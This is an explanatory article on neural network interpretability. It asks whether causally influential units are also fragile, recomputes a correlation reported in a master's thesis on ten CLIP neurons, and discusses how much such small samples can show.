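# Are the Most Causally Influential Units in a Neural Network Also the Most Fragile?

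## What does it mean for a unit to be influential, and what does it mean for it to be fragile?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that control this arithmetic, until the outputs are good. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what the individual parts of the finished network do. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what these parts do, have learned that a network can lose some of them with almost no effect, while losing a few others ruins the output.

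Are the units that matter most also the ones whose own behaviour is least stable when something disturbs the network? The answer depends on how we measure "matter" and "stable". On one common reading of "fragile", the answer is yes by definition.

### Units, activations and weights

The neuron is the smallest part of a network that people usually study. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function (often one that replaces negative values with zero). The result is its activation, a single number for a given input, which later layers multiply by further weights. So a neuron has incoming weights, which determine what makes it active, and outgoing weights, which determine how its activity affects the rest of the network. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false statements by language models,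 treats both sets of weights as part of the neuron and measures how much each set changes during further training.

The word "unit" here means any part of a network that a researcher can measure and intervene on separately, including neurons, channels, attention heads and the latents of sparse autoencoders. In image networks, a channel repeats one computation at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations. An attention head, a component of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), moves information between positions in a text and outputs a list of numbers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the options and explains why many researchers have moved away from neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and a single concept often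 spreads over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of many. These directions, the SAE's latents, tend to be easier to interpret, but the SAE adds something that was not in the original network.

### Influence

Watching a unit does not show that it matters. It may be active whenever a dog appears while the later layers make no use of it. Researchers therefore intervene: they force the unit to a different value, let the rest of the network run on from there, and look at the output. The unit's influence, or causal effect, is how much the output changes. Mueller and colleagues write it as an indirect effect:

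$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a score of the output on input $x$, $z_1$ is the value the unit $z$ takes without intervention, and $z_2$ is the value the researcher replaces it with. The measured influence depends heavily on the choice of $z_2$.

Ablation switches the unit off by setting it to a reference value. Zero ablation sets its activity to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to the unit's value on another input, picked at random.

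Amplification instead increases a unit's activity. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) found a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that favours the word "dog", and held its activity at a very high value. When asked for its favourite animal, the unmodified model sometimes named dogs and often elephants, cats or sloths, while the modified model always answered with dogs. Bocini's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025) scores ten neurons of the image model CLIP for both influence and stability. It multiplies each neuron's activity by 0 and, separately, by 2, then averages the two shifts in the output.

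Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one unit's activation replaced by the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. This is repeated for every unit of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a unit that represents the language or the sentence type has little effect on the answer, while patching one that represents the landmark's identity has a larger effect.

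The choice among these methods changes which units rank as most influential. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a unit's value deletes information that later layers need, and can also "spoof" those layers by feeding them a value that belongs to a different input or to no normal input. Only the damage from deletion measures what the unit contributed. They scored the attention heads and larger blocks of GPT-2 small on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, then compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a careful patching experiment. The rank correlation (which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones) was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for their own method, which sets the unit to whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component, that constant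 did only 11% of the damage that zero did, so most of the damage from zeroing that component apparently came from spoofing.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, reports similar gaps. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, which predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) with 60% accuracy before ablation. Accuracy fell to 50% under mean ablation, to 48% under zero ablation, and to between 18% and 27% when they resampled from random or machine-generated text.

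Ablation can also understate influence. Some networks contain backup units that do little until another unit fails, then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the original unit's contribution, so ablation revealed only the other 30%. A unit's influence score therefore depends on the method and inputs used to measure it.

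### Three uses of "fragile"

People call a unit fragile, or sensitive, when perturbing the network's input changes the unit's activity a lot. The perturbation may be random noise, or it may be adversarial, meaning it was chosen to mislead the network. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a channel's sensitivity as the absolute difference in its activity between a clean image and its adversarial counterpart, averaged over image pairs.

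People also call a unit fragile if its activity or role changes when the network's weights are changed by added noise, rounding to fewer bits, fine-tuning or further training. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a small code-writing model through training and listed the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar. All 169 lists were still changing at the last checkpoint, long after the model's performance had levelled off on the pieces of grammar for which Wilam could measure it.

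The remaining use is different in kind. Here the *network* is fragile, because it breaks when somebody disturbs the unit. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use the same phrase as Zhang and colleagues, "neuron sensitivity", for the smallest change to a unit's activity that flips the network's answer. For units in the last layer before the output the formula is short. Each class gets a score $s$, a weighted sum of the units' activities, and the highest score wins. To flip the answer from class $a$ to a rival $b$ by changing unit $i$ alone, the change $d_i$ has to close the gap between the two scores, and each unit of change closes it by the difference between two outgoing weights $w$:

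$$d_i = \frac{s_a - s_b}{w_{ib} - w_{ia}}$$

For a given image and rival class, the numerator is the same for every unit in the layer, so the formula distinguishes units only by their outgoing weights. It doesn't include how much unit $i$'s activation changes when the image changes, so a neuron that is "sensitive" in this sense could be perfectly steady.

Suri and Evans measure how badly the network fails when a given unit is disturbed, which is better called dependence than fragility. Dependence is the same as influence, since both are measured by changing the unit and looking at the output, and the two numbers match except in the unusual case where disturbing a unit improves the output. So influential units are "where the network is fragile" by definition. Consistent with this, removing the 20% most sensitive units lowered their image classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points, while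 removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. An influential unit may or may not be fragile in the proper sense, which is that its own activity or role is unstable.

Influence and fragility are easy to confuse. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for neurons that a language model cannot function without. They first add noise to the input and rank every neuron by how much its activity changes. They call this score importance, but in the terms above it is fragility. Then they switch neurons off from the top of the list downwards until the model's predictions collapse. With two neurons off, one 70-billion-parameter model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.46 as the capital of France, and with a third off the probability fell to 0.000005. But the search only tries neurons whose activity changed a lot under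 noise, so it would miss a steady neuron with just as much influence. The result shows that some fragile units are highly influential, but leaves open whether influential units in general are fragile.

Dependence without special fragility does seem to occur. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a set of "keystone" neurons in two Llama models whose joint ablation collapses performance across benchmarks. When the experimenters fine-tuned the whole of each model on mathematics, the keystone weights moved about as far as all the others did. (Weights that move equally far can still change activity by different amounts, so this is suggestive and no more.)

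### A network with two units

Suppose a network has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, two units, A and B, and one output. A copies $p$ and B copies $q$. The output is B's activity plus three times A's. Normally both inputs equal 4, so the output is 16. A disturbance then lowers $p$ slightly, to 3.8, and halves $q$, to 2. A second network is identical except that A copies $q$ and B copies $p$.

| Network | Unit | Copies | Normal activity | Outgoing weight | Influence (zero ablation) | Activity after the disturbance | Change |
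|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $p$ | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.8 | 0.2 (5%) |
| First | B | $q$ | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
| Second | A | $q$ | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
| Second | B | $p$ | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 (5%) |

A is the more influential unit in both networks, by 12 to 4, but it is the steadier unit in the first and the less steady one in the second. As a result, the disturbance lowers the output from 16 to 13.4 in the first network and to 9.8 in the second. Dependence doesn't reveal this difference, because removing A lowers the output by 12 in either network. A unit's fragility comes from what lies upstream of it (its incoming weights and which inputs the disturbance hits), while its influence comes from its normal activity and what lies downstream. The arithmetic doesn't require any relationship between the two. If influence and fragility are correlated in real networks,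 the correlation must come from training or from how they were measured.

Turning the first network into the second is a weight perturbation, and it shows why the definition of fragility has to mention role as well as activity. A's activity on the normal input is 4 both before and after the rewiring, so comparing activity alone would make A look stable even though it now responds to a different input.

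The method of intervention matters even here. If we patch in a unit's value from the disturbed input instead of setting it to zero, A's influence in the first network is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and B's is 2, so B is more influential. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a general version of this product to estimate patching effects quickly. They multiply the change in the unit's activity between the two inputs by the rate at which the output responds to the unit. A unit whose activity is the same on both inputs scores zero, however large its outgoing weights.

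Which unit counts as more fragile also depends on whether we measure the change in absolute terms or relative to normal activity. If we multiply A's incoming weight in the first network by 20 and divide its outgoing weight by 20, the output stays the same for every input, and so does A's influence under zero ablation (one instance of a general freedom to rescale weights). But A's activity is now normally 80, and the disturbance takes it to 76. A has moved by 4 and B by 2, so A is more fragile in absolute terms. Relative to normal activity, A has still moved by 5% and B by 50%, so B is more fragile. Zhang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both rank units by absolute change. Bocini divides average activity on disturbed images by average activity on clean ones and inverts the ratio if it exceeds 1, which would give A 0.95 and B 0.5. The relative measure has a weakness, since a unit that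 is normally almost silent can triple its activity with little effect downstream. But when units' normal activity levels differ greatly, an absolute ranking partly reflects those levels.

### Why the answer matters

Several practical techniques choose units for their influence under one set of conditions and then rely on them under another. Monitoring watches a unit's activity for signs of trouble, steering amplifies or suppresses it to change what the model does, pruning deletes units with little influence to make the network smaller, and editing rewrites the weights around units that seem to store a fact. If the most influential units were also the least stable, choosing by influence would pick out the units most likely to behave differently later. The original experiment would not reveal this because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts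 used to produce it. In Wilam's code model, only 14% of the neurons that responded most to a piece of grammar early in training were still among the top responders at the end. Wilam could not distinguish the damage from removing the early set from the final model from the damage caused by removing a random set of the same size. The estimated damage was still somewhat higher for the early set, based on 14 pieces of grammar, so those neurons may have kept a little influence. Removing the up-to-date set did clearly more damage.

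## What did the ten-neuron study find, and do its published numbers agree?

In a master's thesis submitted at EPFL in Lausanne in August 2025, Bocini directly claims that influential units are fragile. The thesis followed work in Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School. In one sentence of the results chapter, Bocini reports a "causality–robustness trade-off" among ten neurons, with a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of −0.76 and a p-value of 0.011. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear in about one sample in ninety.

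The next page of the thesis lists both scores for all ten neurons, and repeating the calculation with them gives +0.02.

### What Bocini set out to measure

The trade-off was a side finding that appears in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. The thesis is mainly about how to tell whether somebody has understood a neuron. Bocini argues that a neuron that is active for pictures of dogs isn't necessarily a "dog detector", because it may not influence the output, may stop responding when the picture is slightly altered, or may respond to something people wouldn't recognise as a dog. Bocini therefore scores each neuron on selectivity, causal impact, robustness and human recognisability, and averages the four scores.

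The model is CLIP RN50x4, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. Its image network, an enlarged version of the standard ResNet-50, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 640 numbers that can be compared with the embedding of a text. OpenAI, which built the model, reported that most of its neurons were readily interpretable, which makes it a natural choice for testing such interpretations. Bocini studied the last layer before the network pools information from across the picture. This layer has 2,560 channels, which the thesis calls neurons, and each produces a 9 × 9 map of activations. The highest of the 81 values counts as the channel's activity for that picture.

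Bocini picked ten channels to cover a variety of concepts, from Donald Trump and Arabic writing to puppies and mushrooms. Some came from earlier research, and others from screening for channels that responded to one concept. Selectivity measures how well a channel's activity separates pictures of its concept from other pictures, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. All ten channels score 0.999 or 1.000 because Bocini chose them for being selective, so the differences between them have to come from the other three scores.

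For the human recognisability score, 110 people recruited online typed what they saw in each picture. The score is the share of pictures strongly activating the channel in which people recognised the concept. These include pictures that an optimisation procedure generated to activate the channel as much as possible, and people mostly failed to recognise anything in those.

### The two scores behind the trade-off

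Bocini measures causal impact by how far the embedding moves. If $E(x)$ is the normal embedding of picture $x$ and $E_\lambda(x)$ is the embedding with the channel's whole activation map multiplied by $\lambda$, the relative shift is

$$\Delta_\lambda(x) = \frac{\lVert E_\lambda(x) - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of the list of 640 numbers treated as a vector. The raw score averages this shift for ablation ($\lambda = 0$) and doubling ($\lambda = 2$) over about 30 undisturbed pictures of the concept:

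$$C_{\text{raw}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\Delta_0} + \overline{\Delta_2}\right)$$

Bocini then converts this to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula $C = 1 - e^{-C_{\text{raw}}}$. If the published table lists the converted scores, as the text implies, the most influential channel shifts the embedding by about 37% of its length on average, and the least influential by about 9%.

To intervene, Bocini had to rebuild the last part of the network outside the original software, and a mistake there could have looked like a causal effect. Bocini therefore ran the rebuilt part with $\lambda = 1$, which should change nothing, and excluded any case where the embedding had an absolute difference of more than $10^{-6}$ from the original. This check makes an error in the intervention itself less likely.

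For robustness, Bocini calculates the ratio $r$ of disturbed to clean average activity separately for "benign" and adversarial disturbances, then averages the two results:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(r_{\text{benign}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{adv}})\right], \qquad \sigma(r) = \min(r, 1/r)$$

A channel that keeps 40% of its activity under benign disturbance and 20% under attack has a robustness score of 0.3. Low robustness means fragility to input perturbation, so a negative correlation between $C$ and $R$ would mean that more influential channels tend to be more fragile. Both scores depend on a channel's clean activity. Switching the channel off removes that activity, doubling the channel adds it again, and the robustness score divides by it. This shared dependence would matter a good deal if the scores turned out to be correlated.

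The formula compares averages, so it can miss some instability. A channel whose activity doubled on some pictures and disappeared on others could keep the same average and get a perfect score.

The benign disturbances were random noise, at three strengths, and mosaics, in which Bocini shuffled 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture. The caption of the overview figure lists blur, compression and small geometric shifts instead of mosaics, but the worked example shows mosaics. Shuffling three quarters of a picture is a large change to call benign, but Bocini restricts the robustness score to disturbed pictures in which people still recognised the concept, so the score shouldn't penalise a channel for missing something that was no longer visible.

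The adversarial pictures came from a standard attack that changes the pixels in small steps to mislead the model as much as possible. Bocini doesn't state how large the changes were, or whether the attack targeted the channel itself or the model's output. That affects what the score means, because an attack aimed at a channel would make almost any channel look fragile.

In the worked example, the disturbances cut the sailboat channel's activity from 2.82 to 1.08 on one photograph, from 1.99 to 0.18 on another and from 3.49 to 0.49 on a third, though people could still recognise a boat in all three. The channel's overall robustness is 0.161, and the most robust of the ten channels scores only 0.478. All ten are therefore fragile to some degree, and the question is whether the more influential ones are more fragile.

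### Recomputing the correlation

In the appendix, Bocini gives a second correlation for the same two scores, a Pearson correlation of −0.130. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the scores, whereas Spearman's uses only their order. Bocini calls all the correlations between the four scores weak and takes this as support for treating the scores as distinct. Bocini therefore reports a strong relationship between causal impact and robustness in the main text but almost none in the appendix.

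Both numbers could be correct for the same data. If nine channels ranked in roughly opposite orders on the two measures and the tenth scored very high on both, that channel could pull the Pearson correlation towards zero while the rank correlation stayed clearly negative. So we have to check the numbers against the scores. In the table below, rank 1 is the highest score in each column.

| Channel | Causal impact | Rank | Robustness | Rank | Rank difference | Squared |
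|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion Model | 0.310 | 1 | 0.067 | 9 | −8 | 64 |
| Trump | 0.279 | 2 | 0.239 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Fire | 0.216 | 3 | 0.377 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic Alphabet | 0.207 | 4 | 0.478 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Puppies | 0.198 | 5 | 0.040 | 10 | −5 | 25 |
| Raised Hand | 0.177 | 6 | 0.234 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Droplets | 0.157 | 7 | 0.313 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Sailboat | 0.136 | 8 | 0.161 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
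| Australia | 0.102 | 9 | 0.314 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Mushrooms | 0.084 | 10 | 0.168 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | | | | 162 |

There are no ties, so the usual formula for the rank correlation applies, with $d$ for a channel's rank difference and $n$ for the number of channels:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{972}{990} \approx +0.02$$

For the rank correlation to be −0.76, the squared rank differences would have to total about 290. The Pearson correlation of the same columns is −0.134, which differs from the appendix's figure by a small amount that rounding could explain.

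The correlation is near zero because the five most influential channels include both the two steadiest (Arabic Alphabet and Fire) and the two least steady (Puppies and Fashion Model). Fashion Model is the best example of a trade-off, with the highest causal impact and nearly the lowest robustness. It contributes 64 of the 162 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, the rank correlation of the remaining nine channels is +0.33. Dropping any other single channel gives a correlation between −0.13 and +0.12.

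### Checks on the discrepancy

The standard conversion gives the reported p-value for a rank correlation of −0.76 with ten units. So the numbers in Bocini's sentence agree with one another, but they don't match the table.

Converting the causal score to a 0–1 scale can't account for the gap, because the conversion preserves the order of the channels and Spearman's correlation depends only on order. The scores also vary slightly with the random seed (the starting point for the random choices in the procedure). Between two seeds, a channel's causal impact changed by at most 0.0181 and its robustness by at most 0.0129. If we shift all twenty scores by those maximum amounts, each in the direction that most favours a trade-off, the rank correlation reaches only −0.38.

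A mistyped score in the table is unlikely, since every channel's overall score equals the average of its four listed scores, up to rounding. The −0.76 also doesn't seem to belong to a different pair of columns. The rank correlation is −0.14 between causal impact and human recognisability and +0.12 between robustness and human recognisability, and selectivity barely varies.

The trade-off isn't the only figure that doesn't match. Several other numbers in the thesis agree with the table, and several don't:

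| Quantity | Reported in the thesis | Recomputed from the ten channels |
|---|---|---|
| Causal impact and robustness, rank correlation | −0.76 | +0.02 |
| Causal impact and robustness, Pearson | −0.130 | −0.134 |
| Causal impact and human recognisability, Pearson | −0.196 | −0.196 |
| Robustness and human recognisability, Pearson | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Spread of causal impact (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.384 in a figure, 0.589 in the appendix | 0.38 |
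| Average of the three non-human scores against human recognisability, rank correlation | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Extra variance in human recognisability explained by that average, compared with selectivity alone | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average of selectivity, robustness and human recognisability against the overall score, Pearson | 1.000 | 0.97 |

The 0.20 matters most to the thesis. It is one of the main results, and the abstract cites it as evidence that the combined score is a better predictor than selectivity of what people recognise. But on the published scores, the combined score explains essentially nothing beyond what selectivity already explains.

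The table's caption also conflicts with its values. The caption describes Arabic Alphabet as having zero causality, but the table lists it at 0.207, the fourth highest of the ten. Arabic Alphabet is also the steadiest channel, so a causal score of zero would favour a trade-off. Replacing 0.207 with zero moves the rank correlation to −0.37, about half of what Bocini reports. The caption also describes Raised Hand as moderately selective, though its listed selectivity is 0.999.

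The main text also reports effect sizes above 2 for most pairs of scores, where an effect size is the average difference between two scores divided by how much that difference varies from channel to channel. In the appendix, only two of the six pairs exceed 2, selectivity against causal impact (11.34) and selectivity against robustness (5.58). None of the other four exceeds 1.64. Bocini treats the large effect sizes as confirming that the scores are statistically independent, but they can't show that, because two scores can have very different averages and still rank the channels in exactly the same order.

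These mismatches suggest that the thesis mixes figures from more than one version of the data or analysis. The thesis doesn't explain them, and we can't tell from the published scores which version produced the −0.76.

### Corrections and stated limits

Bocini does not appear to have published a correction or a later version. A footnote in the thesis mentions links removed for double-blind review, so at least part of the text was probably written for submission to a conference. ML Anthology's *Kreiman, Gabriel*, an index page of the supervisor's machine-learning papers, listed 21 conference and workshop papers in July 2026, and Bocini was not an author of any of them. (A preprint, or a paper without Kreiman, would not appear there.)

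The thesis lists a GitHub repository for its experimental code, scores and figures. If the repository still contains the scores behind the reported correlation, comparing them with the published table should show where they differ. Until somebody does that, the ten published pairs are better evidence than the reported correlation, because readers can check them and the correlations in the appendix agree with them. The pairs show no trade-off and no clear tendency for influential channels to be steadier.

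The study covers only one model, one layer and ten highly selective channels. Bocini acknowledges this and proposes repeating the measurements on more neurons, in more layers, and in other kinds of network, including language models. Bocini doesn't discuss how far the trade-off in particular might generalise, but does leave significance tests off the figure of correlations in the appendix because the sample is so small. The ten channels make up 0.4% of the layer, and Bocini picked them because they were unusually easy to interpret, so even a correctly calculated correlation among them might not hold for the other 2,550.

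## What can a correlation over ten units show?

The rank correlation describes only the ten CLIP neurons that Bocini scored, whether the correct value is the reported −0.76 or the recomputed +0.02. A sample that small can be a very poor guide to whether influential neurons tend to be fragile across the whole layer or in other networks.

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, give an example from an online personality study. They recalculated the correlation between two questionnaire scales after each new participant. After 20 people it was 0.69, with a p-value below 0.001. After 274 people it was 0.26. The early participants happened to show a much stronger correlation than the later ones.

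### Intervals for the two figures

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. The method for calculating it captures the true value in about 95% of random samples. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, so the sampling error around a strong correlation is lopsided, and simply adding and subtracting a margin doesn't work well. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale:

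$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

On the stretched scale, the error is roughly normal, and its typical size (the standard error) depends only on the number of units $n$. For $r = -0.76$ and $n = 10$, $z$ is −0.996 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.378. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.737 and −0.255. Converting these endpoints back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives an interval for the correlation from −0.94 to −0.25.

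Fisher designed this for Pearson correlations. Rank correlations vary a little more from sample to sample, so Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$. That widens the interval to between −0.95 and −0.15, but they tested their correction only on samples of 20 or more. Bishara and Hittner (2016), in *Confidence intervals for correlations when data are not normal*, tested an older correction on samples of ten. It multiplies the standard error by 1.03, and the resulting intervals contained the true rank correlation about 95% of the time for population correlations of both 0 and 0.5. With this correction, the interval runs from −0.94 to −0.23.

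So if −0.76 were the right figure for the ten neurons, the trade-off in the layer could be anything from nearly perfect to weak.

The same calculation for +0.02 gives an interval from −0.62 to +0.64. The interval excludes a trade-off as strong as −0.76, but not a moderate trade-off or an equally moderate tendency for influential neurons to be steadier. The published scores therefore don't support Bocini's claim, but they don't show that it is false either.

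Both intervals assume that the ten neurons are a random sample, but Bocini hand-picked them. Strictly, the intervals show how much the correlation would vary across random samples of ten neurons.

### Power and exaggeration

A study's power is its chance of getting a statistically significant result (usually p below 0.05) if the true effect has a given size. With ten units, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation is −0.3, which would be a modest trade-off but still worth knowing about, the chance of a significant result is only about 13%. Any significant correlation would also be more than twice the size of the true one.

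Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two errors that low power produces among significant results. They measure Type M (magnitude) errors with the exaggeration ratio, the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. A Type S (sign) error occurs when a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In their calculations, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%. At the conventional target of 80% power, significant estimates are about 12% too large on average and almost never have the wrong sign.

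The table applies the same reasoning to ten units, using Fisher's approximation. The last column shows how many units a study would need for 80% power.

| True correlation | Chance of significance with ten units | Minimum exaggeration if significant | Chance of wrong sign if significant | Units for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6% | 6.5 times | 22% | about 780 |
| −0.3 | 13% | 2.2 times | 2% | about 85 |
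| −0.5 | 31% | 1.3 times | 0.1% | about 29 |
| −0.7 | 63% | none | below 0.1% | about 14 |

Ten units give 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.79 or stronger.

Choosing a row means assuming an effect size, and Gelman and Carlin insist that this should come from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small sample is likely to be inflated. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The p-value was 0.015, close to Bocini's 0.011. But earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold. No comparable body of research on influence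 and fragility exists to provide a plausible effect size, so it makes sense to look at several rows.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that they help little with designing studies or interpreting results, and recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest effect that would reach significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman wouldn't use the method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. The disagreement matters little for the ten neurons, because the critical effect size, the 0.65 above, is enough to show that this study could only have reported a strong trade-off or a non-significant one.

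### The thesis's own power analysis

The thesis has no power analysis for correlations. Bocini does include one for paired t-tests in the appendix, and concludes that ten neurons give 80% power to detect large effects. But paired t-tests compare averages, so, like the thesis's effect sizes, they can't reveal a trade-off.

The 80% power figure also appears too high for the t-tests themselves. Bocini defines a large effect as an average difference of at least 0.8 standard deviations. With ten neurons, a two-tailed paired test at the usual 5% threshold has about 62% power to detect an effect of 0.8. Reaching 80% would take 15 neurons, or an effect of about 1.0. Power for medium effects (0.5) is about 29%, though Bocini describes it as moderate.

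### How many units would be enough?

Having an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3 would take about 85 units, or about 89 with Bonett and Wright's correction for ranks. Estimating its strength precisely would take more. With 85 units, an observed −0.3 would have an interval from about −0.48 to −0.09, which establishes the direction but leaves the strength quite uncertain. Bonett and Wright calculate that narrowing the interval to a total width of 0.2 takes 334 units.

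In a simulation, Schönbrodt and Perugini drew 100,000 samples from a population with a known correlation, recalculated the correlation as each sample grew from 20 cases to 1,000, and recorded the point after which it stayed within 0.1 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.3, 80% of the samples had reached that point by 212 cases. Their rule of thumb for typical research is about 250 cases. If a researcher can tolerate deviations of 0.2, the figure for the same correlation drops to 51, still five times as many as Bocini had.

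The original code had a misplaced parenthesis, so it measured deviations on the ordinary correlation scale, although the paper described them on Fisher's stretched scale. Schönbrodt posted corrected code in *corEvol*, as nicebread, closely reproducing the published table and adding figures for the stretched scale. On that scale, about 260 cases are needed whatever the true correlation. The correction also argues that the ordinary scale was the better choice anyway.

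None of these numbers is large for a layer with 2,560 channels, since a computer can ablate and double every one of them. In Bocini's design, the human check on the disturbed pictures takes the most work, so a larger study would probably have to use disturbances mild enough to need no such check.

### Six pairs of scores

Four scores for each neuron make six pairs to test for correlation. If no pair were truly correlated and the tests were independent, at least one would still come out significant at the 0.05 level about 26% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises Bocini's p-value from 0.011 to 0.066, which is above 0.05.

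One could argue for multiplying the p-value by less than six. Selectivity hardly varies among the ten neurons, so the three pairs that include it had little chance of producing a notable correlation, and multiplying by three gives 0.033. No correction would be necessary if Bocini had predicted this particular trade-off before looking at the data, but Bocini doesn't mention a prediction in the thesis and presents the trade-off as supporting evidence for something else. One could also argue for more than six, since Bocini uses both Pearson and Spearman correlations. Bocini corrected the p-values for differences between average scores but doesn't mention a correction for the trade-off.

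### Noisy scores and a narrow selection

So far the concern has been that a small sample can produce a correlation that is too strong. Measurement error usually has the opposite effect. If each neuron's scores contain random error, the error blurs the order of the neurons and pulls the correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_C \times \text{rel}_R}$$

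The reliability ("rel") of a score is the share of its variation between neurons that reflects real differences. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. It could in principle explain why the published scores show no trade-off, but Bocini's standard errors make that unlikely. Among the ten neurons, the variance of causal impact is 0.0052, and the average squared standard error is 0.00034, so about 7% of the variation is error. For robustness it is about 6%. The reliabilities are therefore about 0.93 and 0.94, and a true correlation of −0.30 would shrink only to −0.28. (The appendix puts all standard errors at 0.007 or less, although the table lists values up to 0.042 for these two scores. The smaller figure would make the reliabilities higher still.)

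These standard errors come from bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times on random resamples of the same data, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of method. A stronger attack or a different kind of ablation might reorder the neurons much more than resampling does, as Li and Janson's comparison of ablation methods suggests. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as −0.3, and the number of units needed for 80% power would rise from about 20 to about 85. The formula also assumes the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is doubtful when both scores use the neuron's activity on the same clean pictures.

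Choosing only highly selective neurons can weaken a correlation too. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it predicts performance much less well. If selection leaves influence with only a fraction $u$ of its normal spread, a correlation $r$ across the whole layer becomes

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

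With half the spread, −0.5 becomes −0.28. This formula applies when researchers select on influence directly. Bocini selected on selectivity, which narrows the range of influence only if the two are related, and nobody has published scores for the other 2,550 channels that would show whether they are. The ten do differ a good deal in influence, so the narrowing may not be severe. (Selecting neurons for a good *combination* of scores is a separate problem, since it can create a trade-off where none exists.)

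### A thousand neurons from one model

Measuring more neurons works well if the question is about one layer of CLIP. Scoring all 2,560 channels would eliminate sampling error, because no neurons would be left unmeasured.

Measuring more neurons helps much less with the question of whether influential units are fragile in neural networks generally. The neurons in a layer share a training run, data and architecture. If something about that run made influential neurons fragile, it could affect all of them, and measuring more of them wouldn't reveal that another network is different. Neurons can also be near-copies of one another. If a layer of 1,000 neurons consisted of 100 groups of ten that behaved alike, it would contain roughly as much information as 100 independent neurons, and the usual formulas would give intervals about three times too narrow.

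We can put a number on the difference between models. Suppose the true correlation varies from one network to another with a standard deviation of $\tau$ on Fisher's scale. If we measure $n$ independent units in each of $m$ networks and average the results, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{1}{m(n-3)}}$$

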